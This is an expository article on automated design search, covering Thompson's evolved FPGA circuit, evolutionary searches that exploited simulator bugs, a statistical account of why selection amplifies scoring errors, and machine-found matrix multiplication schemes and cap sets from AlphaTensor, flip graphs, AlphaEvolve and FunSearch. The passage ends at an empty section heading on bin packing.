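*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran the search on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire, instead of in a simulator. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells.

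The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no external components for measuring time. A signal crosses one cell in a few billionths of a second, while the waves the circuit had to distinguish last a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a second.

For each check, a computer loaded a candidate onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of two different tones and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The score was the difference between the two averages. Earlier attempts that recorded only whether the voltage counted as a logical 0 or 1 had failed because small improvements did not raise the score. The measuring equipment also gave slightly different readings for the two tones even when a circuit merely copied its input to its output, and the search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson corrected the scoring formula.

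The experiment took about two weeks, with 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations and five seconds per check. The final circuit separated the tones perfectly and used only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. Thompson suggested that these cells affected the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

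A search using a simulator that treats the cells as logic gates would not have found this circuit. Later analysis showed that the circuit's internal signals did not change while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output responded to how long it had been high. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this behaviour.

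A physical test covers only the conditions present during the search. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range to which the chip had been exposed. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, short false pulses appeared in the output for one of the tones. The circuit's score fell by about 7% when it was moved to another part of the same chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model.

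These faults were milder than the story's reputation suggests. Another circuit in the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect on the new part of the chip, and a further 100 generations made performance there perfect again. But a manufacturer can't run a new search for every chip it sells, and chips of the same model differ. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four modern FPGAs of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%.

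Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so this would need more equipment but no more time. It would also prevent designs from relying on some of the physical quirks that had made the circuit so small.

### Exploits of simulated physics

A design that depends on a quirk of its simulator will not work anywhere else. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose the best of 90 submissions, so the collection shows which kinds of exploits occur, but not how often they occur.

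In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator advanced time in small steps and used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors this causes grow quickly with the speed of the motion. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. If ωh is 0.1, the weight gains 1% of its energy per step. If it bounces ten times as fast, its energy doubles with every step. Sims's search produced creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water on energy that came from nowhere.

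Nick Cheney's group used a soft-robot simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search then favoured robots with only a few cells. During the long time steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them out with a strong corrective force. The robots vibrated and slid along the ground without walking.

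In 1997, Robert Feldt searched for software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Programs scored better when they put less force on the aircraft and its pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does after 65,535. The simulator therefore recorded a gentle landing, although the force would have torn a real aircraft apart.

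Some of the failures that Lehman and colleagues describe came from the choice of reward rather than from errors in the simulated physics. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, the search produced tall, rigid ones that fell over. Real tall objects also pick up speed when they fall, so a more accurate simulator would have given the same result.

### Why selection finds the errors

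A simple model shows why these cases are not just bad luck. Suppose that

score = true quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The standard deviation of quality is *t* and that of error is *s*. How much of a winner's score should one expect to be error?

Write *y* for the score, *e* for the error, and let *b* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²). The covariance of *e* − *by* with the score is *s*² − *b*(*s*² + *t*²), which is zero. For normally distributed quantities like these, zero covariance means independence. So *e* − *by* averages zero whatever the score is, and a candidate with score *y* has an expected error of

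*s*² / (*s*² + *t*²) × *y*.

The search picks its winner by score alone, so the formula holds for the winner too. Error makes up about 1% of the winning score if the simulator's errors are a tenth as large as the differences in quality, and half of it if the two are equally large (*s* = *t* = 1).

With *s* = *t* = 1, scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution lies on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 6.9. About half of that is quality and half is error, although the average error over all million candidates is zero. The winner is still a good design, but its quality is only about half its score, so a bridge or a circuit with a fixed safety margin may fail.

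Errors in real simulators are rarely so regular. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 also triggers a bug that adds 20 points to its score, whatever its quality.

| Candidates tried | Winning score, no bug | True quality, no bug | Winning score, with bug | True quality, with bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 (in 99% of searches) | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 22 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 25 | 2.7 |

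A search of a thousand candidates will probably never trigger the bug. A search of a million, using the same simulator, will trigger it about ten times and select one of those ten candidates. The selected design's true quality is less than half that of the design the smaller search would have found. An evolutionary search can select such a design after trying far fewer candidates, because the offspring of a candidate that triggers the bug often trigger it too.

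Nothing in this argument depends on the subject, so it applies equally to simulators of computer systems and of quantum devices.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to add noise. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, developed minimal simulations for evolving robot controllers. The programmer models only the few features of the world that the behaviour needs, such as how a sensor responds to a nearby wall. Everything else varies at random between trials, so a controller that relies on any of it will fail in some trials. The repeated changes to the ST5 antenna's angles and wires served the same purpose. Each candidate needs several simulations, and the surviving designs are conservative and may perform somewhat worse. The programmer also has to know in advance which features matter, and noise does not correct errors in the part of the model that stays fixed.

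Another remedy is to score each candidate with a second simulator and average the two scores. If their errors are independent, averaging halves the variance of the error, so with *s* = *t* = 1 the error's share of the winning score falls from a half to a third. If both simulators take the same time to run, the computing time for a million candidates now covers only 500,000. The winner's true quality still rises from about 3.4 to about 3.9, because the best of half a million draws is nearly as extreme as the best of a million.

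Averaging the scores from two simulators is a poor defence against a bug that adds 20 points in one of them, because the average still rises by 10. Taking the lower score removes the error, as long as the other simulator doesn't have the same bug. However, writing an independent simulator can be a large project.

The last resort is to build the finalists and measure them, as the ST5 team did. This catches errors that every simulator shares, but each test can take weeks, so only a few candidates get one. It also works badly when exploits are common enough to fill the top of the list. In the search of a million candidates above, the ten or so highest scorers all rank there because of the bug, so building the top ten would expose the problem but produce no good designs.

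When a search exploits an error in a simulator, someone has to repair the simulator and run the search again. Sims and Cheney's group did so, and got creatures that moved more realistically. William Punch had less success working with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search first put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They corrected the model, but the next search broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

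## Matrix multiplication schemes found by machine, from 2022

A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether a scheme for multiplying small matrices works for all inputs. This check doesn't use a simulator, so a search for such schemes can't exploit a simulator's errors.

A matrix is a table of numbers. To get the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product of A and B, one multiplies the numbers in row *i* of A by those in column *j* of B, pair by pair, and adds up the results. For two 2×2 matrices this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

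```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11             c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)             c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)             c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)
```

Expanding m2 + m4, for example, gives a21·b11 + a22·b11 + a22·b21 − a22·b11. The a22·b11 terms cancel and leave the correct formula for c21.

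Strassen's scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worth the one multiplication it saves when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices, because the scheme never swaps the order of an *a* and a *b*. To multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices, one cuts each into four 512×512 blocks and computes the seven block products in the same way. With ten rounds of halving, this takes 7^10 multiplications, about 282 million, instead of 8^10, about 1.07 billion.

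*Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) derives that the number of operations in Strassen's recursive scheme grows as *n*^(log2 7), or about *n*^2.807. The extra additions don't change the exponent, because adding two matrices takes only *n*² steps. A scheme that multiplies *k*×*k* matrices with *r* products has exponent log_*k* *r*. Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 products, which gives the same exponent. Using 48 products would lower it to log4 48, or about 2.792.

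### A scheme as a sum of simple terms

The matrix multiplication tensor for two 2×2 matrices, A and B, is a three-way array with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the result. Eight cells hold a 1, because the product of their two entries is a term in the sum for their entry of the result, and the rest hold 0.

Each product in a scheme contributes a simple term to the array. The term has a weight for every entry of A, of B and of the result, and the value in each cell is its three weights multiplied together. For m2, the nonzero weights are 1 on a21 and a22, 1 on b11, 1 on c21 and −1 on c22. The term puts 1 in the cells (a21, b11, c21) and (a22, b11, c21), and −1 in (a21, b11, c22) and (a22, b11, c22). Only the 1 in (a21, b11, c21) belongs in the target, and Strassen's other terms cancel the other three values. A scheme with *r* products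 is equivalent to a sum of *r* simple terms that equals the target array. The smallest possible *r* is the array's *rank*.

To check a scheme, a program adds up the terms in every cell and compares the totals with the target. Richard Brent wrote these conditions as equations in 1970, one for each cell, which gives *n*^6 equations for *n*×*n* matrices. *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (Sun, 2026) therefore certifies its scheme with 729 equations. A 4×4 scheme with 48 products has 4,096 cells with 48 terms each, or 196,608 elementary products in total, and checking them takes a computer far less than a second.

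Passing this check proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices, because the formulas agree symbol by symbol. Finding a scheme with 48 products requires solving 4,096 cubic equations in 2,304 unknown weights.

### AlphaTensor

In October 2022 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, an extension of its game-playing program AlphaZero. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the search for a scheme as a single-player game. The game starts from the target array. In each move, the player chooses a simple term with whole-number weights from −2 to 2 and subtracts it from the array. If every cell reaches zero, the chosen terms add up to the target, so the list of moves is a correct scheme.

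The player loses one point per move, and a player who runs out of moves loses more points based on an estimate of how many terms are still missing. For 4×4 matrices, a move sets 48 weights, so there are 5^48, or about 3.6 × 10^33, possible moves. A neural network generates a few of them, a tree search explores where they lead, and the network learns from the results.

An untrained network wins almost no games, so it has few wins to learn from. The team therefore also trained it on arrays built by adding random simple terms together. Adding terms is easier than taking an array apart, so this method produces as many solved examples as needed.

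AlphaTensor's best-known results are for arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. It reduced the number of multiplications needed from 49 to 47 for 4×4 matrices and from 98 to 96 for 5×5 matrices. The 47-multiplication scheme fails for ordinary numbers because the terms in some cells add up to a nonzero even number instead of 0. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor improved some rectangular cases, such as multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, which went from 80 multiplications to 76. The computer scientist Josh Alman told Quanta Magazine in *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* that it was "like a proof of concept for something that could become a breakthrough".

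### Flip graphs

Within a week, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had a 95-product scheme for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, one fewer than AlphaTensor's. They used no neural network. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, explain that they took random walks from one correct scheme to another. Suppose a scheme contains two products with the same left factor:

- *x*·*y*, which it adds to output 1
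- *x*·*z*, which it adds to output 2

A *flip* replaces them with

- *x*·(*y* + *z*), which it adds to output 1
- *x*·*z*, which it adds to output 2 and subtracts from output 1

Output 1 still receives *x*·*y*, since *x*(*y* + *z*) − *xz* = *xy*. The number of products is the same, but *y* + *z* may now match a factor elsewhere in the scheme, which makes new flips possible.

A *reduction* removes a product from the scheme. If the scheme computes *x*·*y*, *x*·*z* and, for output 3, *x*·(*y* + *z*), it can add the first two products to output 3 and drop the third.

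The walk starts from a known scheme, such as the schoolbook method, and makes random flips until a reduction appears. Reductions are rare, but Kauers and Moosbauer found enough of them to at least match the best known scheme for every size up to 5×5 and to beat it for four sizes.

Flips and reductions always turn a correct scheme into another correct scheme, so the walk can skip the check, which makes each step very fast. The search in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) took more than a billion steps a second on one graphics processor for sizes up to 7×7. It found a 7×7 scheme modulo 2 with 245 products, three fewer than the previous record. Checking that scheme from scratch takes nearly 29 million elementary products, so checking every step in full would make the search far slower. The check has not changed since 1970, and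 the progress since 2022 has come from better ways of proposing schemes.

A walk can reach a scheme whose products share no factors, which leaves no flips to make. In 2024 Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a "plus" move, which splits one product into two. This makes the scheme longer but creates new shared factors. Medley and colleagues proved that, modulo 2, flips and plus moves can turn any scheme into any other, although the proof gives no useful limit on how long the walk takes.

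Searching fewer schemes also speeds up the walk. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, searched only schemes with a chosen symmetry and reduced the number of products to 93 for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, let the walk move between matrix sizes by adding or deleting a row or column, so a good scheme for one size becomes a starting point for neighbouring sizes.

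### Forty-eight products for 4×4 matrices

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers still took 49 products until May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced a 48-product scheme found by AlphaEvolve. In this system, language models rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator keeps the better versions. Here the program was a numerical search for multiplication schemes.

A numerical search of this kind starts with random weights and adds up the terms they define. It measures the squared difference between the sum and the target array, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that difference. If it ends with weights such as 0.4998 and −1.0003, rounding them to the nearest half gives a candidate for the exact check.

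The weights often do not end up near round numbers, even when the error is tiny. Multiplying A and B by fixed invertible matrices before using a scheme, and undoing the change afterwards, turns one exact scheme into infinitely many others. All of them have zero error, but most have messy weights. The search therefore needs a way to steer the weights towards whole and half numbers that doesn't stop it from finding a solution. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the final version of the search came from 15 successive changes to the starting weights, the error formula and the rule for updating the weights.

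Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, scored each version of the program by the fewest products it reached and by the share of random starts that got there. The second number could reward a version that had become more reliable before it broke any record. These are some of the sizes for which AlphaEvolve found shorter schemes:

| Matrices | Products before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
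| 2×4 times 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4 times 4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 times 4×5 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×4 times 4×8 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |

For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices it only equalled the existing records of 23 and 93.

The 48-product result was new for schemes that work on blocks, but not for multiplying 4×4 tables of numbers. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, points out that a trick Winograd published in 1968 also takes 48. It uses the identity

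*x*1*y*1 + *x*2*y*2 = (*x*1 + *y*2)(*x*2 + *y*1) − *x*1*x*2 − *y*1*y*2.

Each of the 16 results then needs two products instead of four, which makes 32. The products of *x* with *x* depend only on the row of A, and those of *y* with *y* only on the column of B, so each set adds only eight. The identity assumes that *x*₂*y*₂ equals *y*₂*x*₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Winograd's trick does not work on blocks and does not lower the exponent.

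A drawback of AlphaEvolve's scheme was that some of its weights were complex numbers. Multiplying two complex matrices takes three multiplications of real ones, so using the scheme once on blocks of real numbers could take up to 144 real block multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon found an equivalent version without complex numbers, which is listed in Sedoglavic's catalogue at the University of Lille. Their version works for any kind of number that can be halved, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) examines more generally when a complex scheme has an equivalent with ordinary fractions.

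### Border rank

A numerical search can also get closer and closer to a scheme that doesn't exist. Suppose the task is to compute *a*0*b*0 and *a*0*b*1 + *a*1*b*0. An exact scheme needs three products, but two are nearly enough:

*p* = *a*0*b*0

*q* = (*a*0 + ε*a*1)(*b*0 + ε*b*1)

(*q* − *p*)/ε = *a*0*b*1 + *a*1*b*0 + ε*a*1*b*1

Let *a*0 = 2, *a*1 = 3, *b*0 = 5 and *b*1 = 7, so the second output should be 29. With ε = 0.01 the formula gives 29.21, and with ε = 0.001 it gives 29.021. A smaller ε always reduces the error, but ε cannot be zero because the formula divides by it. The *border rank* is the smallest number of products that can make the error arbitrarily small. Here the rank is three and the border rank is two.

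In a numerical search for a two-product scheme, the error will keep falling while some weights grow like 1/ε. Running the search longer or rounding the weights will not produce an exact scheme.

Matrix multiplication also has approximate schemes that use fewer products than any exact scheme. In 2013 Alexey Smirnov found approximate schemes for 3×3 matrices with 20 products, and in October 2026 Andrey Ivanov proved that an exact scheme needs at least 21, whatever kind of number it uses. A search with 20 products could therefore reach an error of a trillionth even though no exact scheme exists. For 5×5 matrices, the border rank (the smallest number of products that allows an arbitrarily small error) is at most 89, while the best known exact scheme has 93 products. A small error at 90 products is therefore no evidence that an exact scheme of that size exists.

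The exact check rejects all these near misses, so they waste computing time but do not produce false records. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, steers the search away from them by pushing the weights towards 0, ±1/2, ±1 and ±2. Every resulting scheme must then satisfy Brent's equations in exact arithmetic.

Approximate schemes are useful in theory because they can be turned into exact algorithms for large matrices by treating ε as a symbol and tracking its powers. The extra work is too small to change the exponent. In 1979 Bini and colleagues reached 2.7799 in this way, already lower than the exponent from 48 products. Schönhage soon reached 2.55, as *Border rank lower bounds beyond weak border apolarity* (2026) recounts, and by 2022 the record was 2.37188. The algorithms with the lowest exponents are far too complicated to use on matrices of any realistic size.

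### The records in December 2026

The table gives the fewest products known for multiplying square matrices. The last column gives the most products a scheme could use and still have an exponent below Strassen's.

| Size | Ordinary numbers | Modulo 2 | To beat Strassen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 7 (1969, proved minimal in 1971) | 7 | – |
| 3×3 | 23 (1976) | 23 (proved minimal in October 2026) | 21 |
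| 4×4 | 48 (May 2025) | 47 (October 2022) | 48 |
| 5×5 | 93 (February 2025) | 93 | 91 |
| 6×6 | 153 (February 2025) | 153 | 152 |

The 6×6 scheme misses narrowly, since Strassen's exponent corresponds to 152.95 products.

In 1976, Julian Laderman published a 3×3 scheme with 23 products. Many people have since looked for one with 22, but they have repeatedly found schemes with 23 instead. Perminov's collection alone has 62,029 of these, and none can be turned into another by a symmetry of the problem.

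In 2026, 23 was proved to be the minimum number of multiplications needed to multiply 3×3 matrices modulo 2. The lower bound had stood at 19 since 2003, then rose to 20 and 21. One proof of the bound of 21, in *A Structural Proof of the Lower Bound 21 for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, came from Qiushi Engine (2026), an autonomous AI research system. Rudich and Rousseau (2026) raised the bound to 22 in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, and Tomar (2026) raised it to 23 in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, using AI tools for much of the technical work.

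Tomar's proof is based on the 22 left factors that a shorter scheme would have. Modulo 2, there are only 511 possible factors, and earlier results limit how many of the 22 can lie in any given subspace. Up to symmetry, 75,327,600 sets of factors satisfy these limits, and an exhaustive search shows that none extends to a complete scheme. Building a version in which Lean's proof kernel checks every step took about 530,000 processor-hours, or 60 years on a single core, whereas showing that 23 products are enough only requires checking 729 equations.

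The result also covers schemes with whole-number weights, because replacing each weight with its remainder modulo 2 would give a scheme modulo 2. It does not cover weights such as 1/2, which have no remainder modulo 2. Perminov puts the minimum number of products between 21 and 23 when fractions are allowed. Only a scheme with 21 products could still beat Strassen's exponent.

The standard way to try to extend the 47-product scheme for 4×4 matrices from arithmetic modulo 2 to ordinary fractions is Hensel lifting. It adds an even correction to each weight so that the equations also hold modulo 4. Any term containing two corrections is a multiple of 4 and drops out, so the corrections only have to solve linear equations. The method repeats this modulo 8, 16 and so on until the weights can be recovered as fractions. Perminov reports in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) that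 the 47-product schemes do not lift. An unrelated scheme with 47 products could still exist. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* poses this as an open problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum.

Records for rectangular matrices have changed faster. In June 2026 Perminov improved the best known schemes for 207 of the 680 sizes with dimensions from 2 to 16, using a laptop and a desktop computer. That brought the number of sizes with an exponent below Strassen's to 52. About a tenth of the improvements came from random walks alone, while most came from combining smaller schemes more cleverly.

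For example, one can multiply a 4×12 matrix by a 12×8 matrix by applying a 20-product scheme to blocks. Each product of blocks takes 14 multiplications, for a total of 280. But eight of the 20 products form four pairs that each share a left factor, and multiplying one block by two others side by side takes 26 multiplications instead of 28, which reduces the total to 272. A scheme with more products than the record can therefore give a lower total when applied to blocks if more of its products share factors.

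### Fewer products and practical speed

Additions also take time. If Strassen's scheme splits each matrix once into blocks with *m* rows and the schoolbook method multiplies the blocks, the total is 14*m*³ + 11*m*² operations. Schoolbook multiplication of the whole matrices takes 16*m*³ − 4*m*². The two totals are equal at *m* = 7.5, when the matrices have 15 rows, and the saving approaches 12.5% as the matrices grow. In practice the break-even size is much larger, because the additions move a lot of data through memory and processors have special circuits for ordinary matrix multiplication.

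Going from 49 products to 48 saves about 2% of the multiplications each time the scheme is used. Applied recursively, one published arrangement of the additions for the version without complex numbers takes about 12.1 × *n*^2.7925 operations, compared with 7 × *n*^2.8074 for Strassen's original scheme. The new scheme therefore needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 10^16 rows, which no computer could store. Because the exponents are so close, even a slightly smaller constant, from a better arrangement of the additions, would greatly lower that threshold.

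Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of additions in schemes for 3×3 matrices. Laderman's original scheme used 98. *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization* (Sidebottom, 2026) gives a scheme with 55 and a Lean proof that it is correct. With its 23 multiplications, the scheme takes 78 operations, compared with 45 for the schoolbook method, so it can save time only when the matrix entries are themselves blocks.

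Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded AlphaTensor for finding schemes that ran fast on a particular chip. The resulting schemes multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than commonly used methods on the same hardware. AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% without reducing the number of products. According to Google DeepMind, the gain came from a better way of dividing the work into pieces.

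## FunSearch: cap sets and bin packing, 2023

In December 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch (short for "searching in the function space"), the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolves short programs that build objects, rather than evolving the objects directly. A language model writes the programs, and a verifier scores what each one builds.

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used FunSearch on problems in pure mathematics and on packing items into bins. They searched among programs because a large object with a regular structure can have a very short description. A few lines of code generate the largest object they found, a list of 237,984 strings of digits.

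### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero in every coordinate. Addition is modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. Geometrically, no three points in the set lie on a line, including lines that leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other.

In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Any two points form a line with exactly one other point, the negative of their sum. For the six pairs here, that point is 02, 20, 22, 22, 21 and 12, none of which is in the set. These are all the remaining points in the grid, so adding any fifth point would complete a line. In four dimensions, the 81 points correspond to the cards of the game SET, and the largest layout without a winning triple has 20 cards.

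Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and around 3^1600 possible sets.

### The loop

The fixed part of the program, the skeleton, is a greedy routine that gives every point a priority, goes through the points from highest priority to lowest, and adds each one that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the priority function. The first version returns 0 for every point, which leaves the points in their original order. If they were in counting order, the routine would pick exactly the points with no coordinate equal to 2, or 256 points in eight dimensions.

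Each round has four steps:

1. The system draws two earlier functions from its database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It writes them into a prompt in order of score, as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, followed by the first line of an unwritten `priority_v2`.
3. The language model writes the rest of `priority_v2`.
4. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards functions that crash, run out of time or memory, or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores.

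The database consists of separate populations called islands. The system periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a copy of one of the best functions on a surviving island. This keeps one early success from taking over the whole search.

Omar Fawzi, who co-wrote the FunSearch paper, points out in his slides *FunSearch* (2026) that the greedy skeleton always produces a valid cap set, even with a senseless priority function, so the search can focus on finding larger ones.

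FunSearch used Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on these problems. A run took on the order of a million samples. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that a run of two million samples, using a free model, would occupy 15 graphics processors and 160 evaluator processes for two days and cost $800 to $1,400. That is about 1.3 seconds of graphics-processor time to write each program and up to 14 seconds of ordinary processor time to run and score it.

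Costs have since fallen. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports that the model calls for all its FunSearch experiments cost about $10, and that larger models brought no noticeable improvement.

### A cap set of 512 points

FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes in dimensions three to seven. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. If those runs cost as much as estimated above, each success cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

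Checking the set takes far less computation. The set has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of points. For each pair, a program computes the one point that would complete a line and looks it up in a 6,561-entry table showing which points belong to the set. This takes about a million additions and runs in a fraction of a second. If none of the computed points is in the set, the record is proved, however the set was found.

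The winning function gave a point a different priority when coordinates in mirrored positions were equal. The researchers used this clue to work out by hand a description of the set as four groups of 128 points. The first group consists of the points with no zeros in which at least two of three mirrored pairs of coordinates are equal, which is exactly half of the 256 points with no zeros.

Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, matched FunSearch's cap set sizes in dimensions three to eight with far fewer model calls. Their model marks parts of its program as adjustable, and an ordinary search then tries combinations of settings, of which a single program can have 10^15. They told the model in the prompt that the score depended on mirrored and neighbouring coordinates. FunSearch had already shown that mirrored coordinates were important, so the hint may account for part of the reduction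 in calls.

### From finite sets to a growth rate

The size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions grows roughly like *C*^*n* for some constant *C*, called the capacity. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on *C*, because joining the coordinates of every point in one cap set to those of every point in another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. The 512-point set in eight dimensions gives a bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. The older 112-point set in six dimensions gives about 2.195, so the new record did not improve the lower bound on the capacity.

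Better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which are lists of recipes for combining small cap sets. A recipe is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, and each digit determines which of three small sets fills that block of coordinates. For example, let digit 0 stand for the set {0} and digit 1 for {1, 2}. The recipes 100, 010 and 001 produce the six points 100, 200, 010, 020, 001 and 002. Three points from three different recipes have two zeros and one nonzero number in the first block, so they cannot add up to zero.

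In general, three points from the small sets must never add up to zero if they come one from each set, or if two come from set 0 and the third from set 1 or 2. For any three recipes in an admissible set, some block has one of these combinations. The recipes also all have the same number of nonzero digits, in different positions. So if two points come from one recipe and the third from another, there is always a block where the first two come from set 0 and the third comes from set 1 or 2.

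Edel's 2004 lower bound of 2.2173 on the cap set capacity stood until *New lower bounds for cap sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised it to 2.2180. FunSearch then raised it to 2.2184 by finding a complete admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each.

The researchers then read the code and saw that the function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Restricting the search to sets with this symmetry leaves far fewer choices, since each choice brings in up to 81 recipes at once. With this restriction, FunSearch found a complete set of 3,003 recipes with 15 digits, and then a partial set of 237,984 recipes with 24 digits, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

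A bare list of 792 strings would probably not have led to this. Three of the five runs succeeded, and all three produced a set with the symmetry, though fewer than 1% of the complete 12-digit sets have it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that symmetric sets need less code to describe, and that language models tend to write code that resembles code written by people.

Runs aimed at the 3,003-recipe target also show how much each part of the system contributed. FunSearch reached the target in two of five runs, but never when the researchers removed the skeleton, the evolution or the islands. When random mutations replaced the language model, the search was still at least 240 recipes short after more than 50 million programs. A SAT solver running 1,024 parallel searches for at least 50 hours each did not get beyond 11-digit sets, even with Tyrrell's hand-made restrictions. But the researchers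 report no run in which the solver was given the new symmetry, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the search method from that of the symmetry.

### How much remained open

Ellenberg and Gijswijt had proved that *C* is at most 2.7551. In 1,000 dimensions, growth at FunSearch's rate gives sets about 2.7 times as large as growth at Tyrrell's, and growth at the upper bound's rate gives sets about 10^94 times as large as growth at FunSearch's. According to *A superlinear improvement on line-free sets* (2026), the only later improvement to the upper bound is a factor of √*n*, which does not change the constant.

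Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, argued that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted because neither the technique nor its contribution to mathematics was exceptional. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the bounds, which supports Davis's view of the mathematics. Davis's view of the technique has held up less well, since by 2026 Omar Fawzi was describing the approach as very widely applied.

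Zhai and colleagues have since raised the lower bound to 2.2203 with a larger admissible set. In June 2026, Hametner and Tyrrell proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that for every cap set there is another, in more dimensions, with a higher growth rate, so no finite cap set can give the exact value of *C* through products alone. Their construction would improve the record only in the 452nd decimal place.

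Naslund then announced a lower bound of 2.22175. In November, *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) raised it to 2.2292, a larger improvement than FunSearch's. Deleting one coordinate from FunSearch's 512-point set makes some points coincide in pairs, and Lu used the 160 points where this happens as part of a new recursive construction.

### Packing bins online

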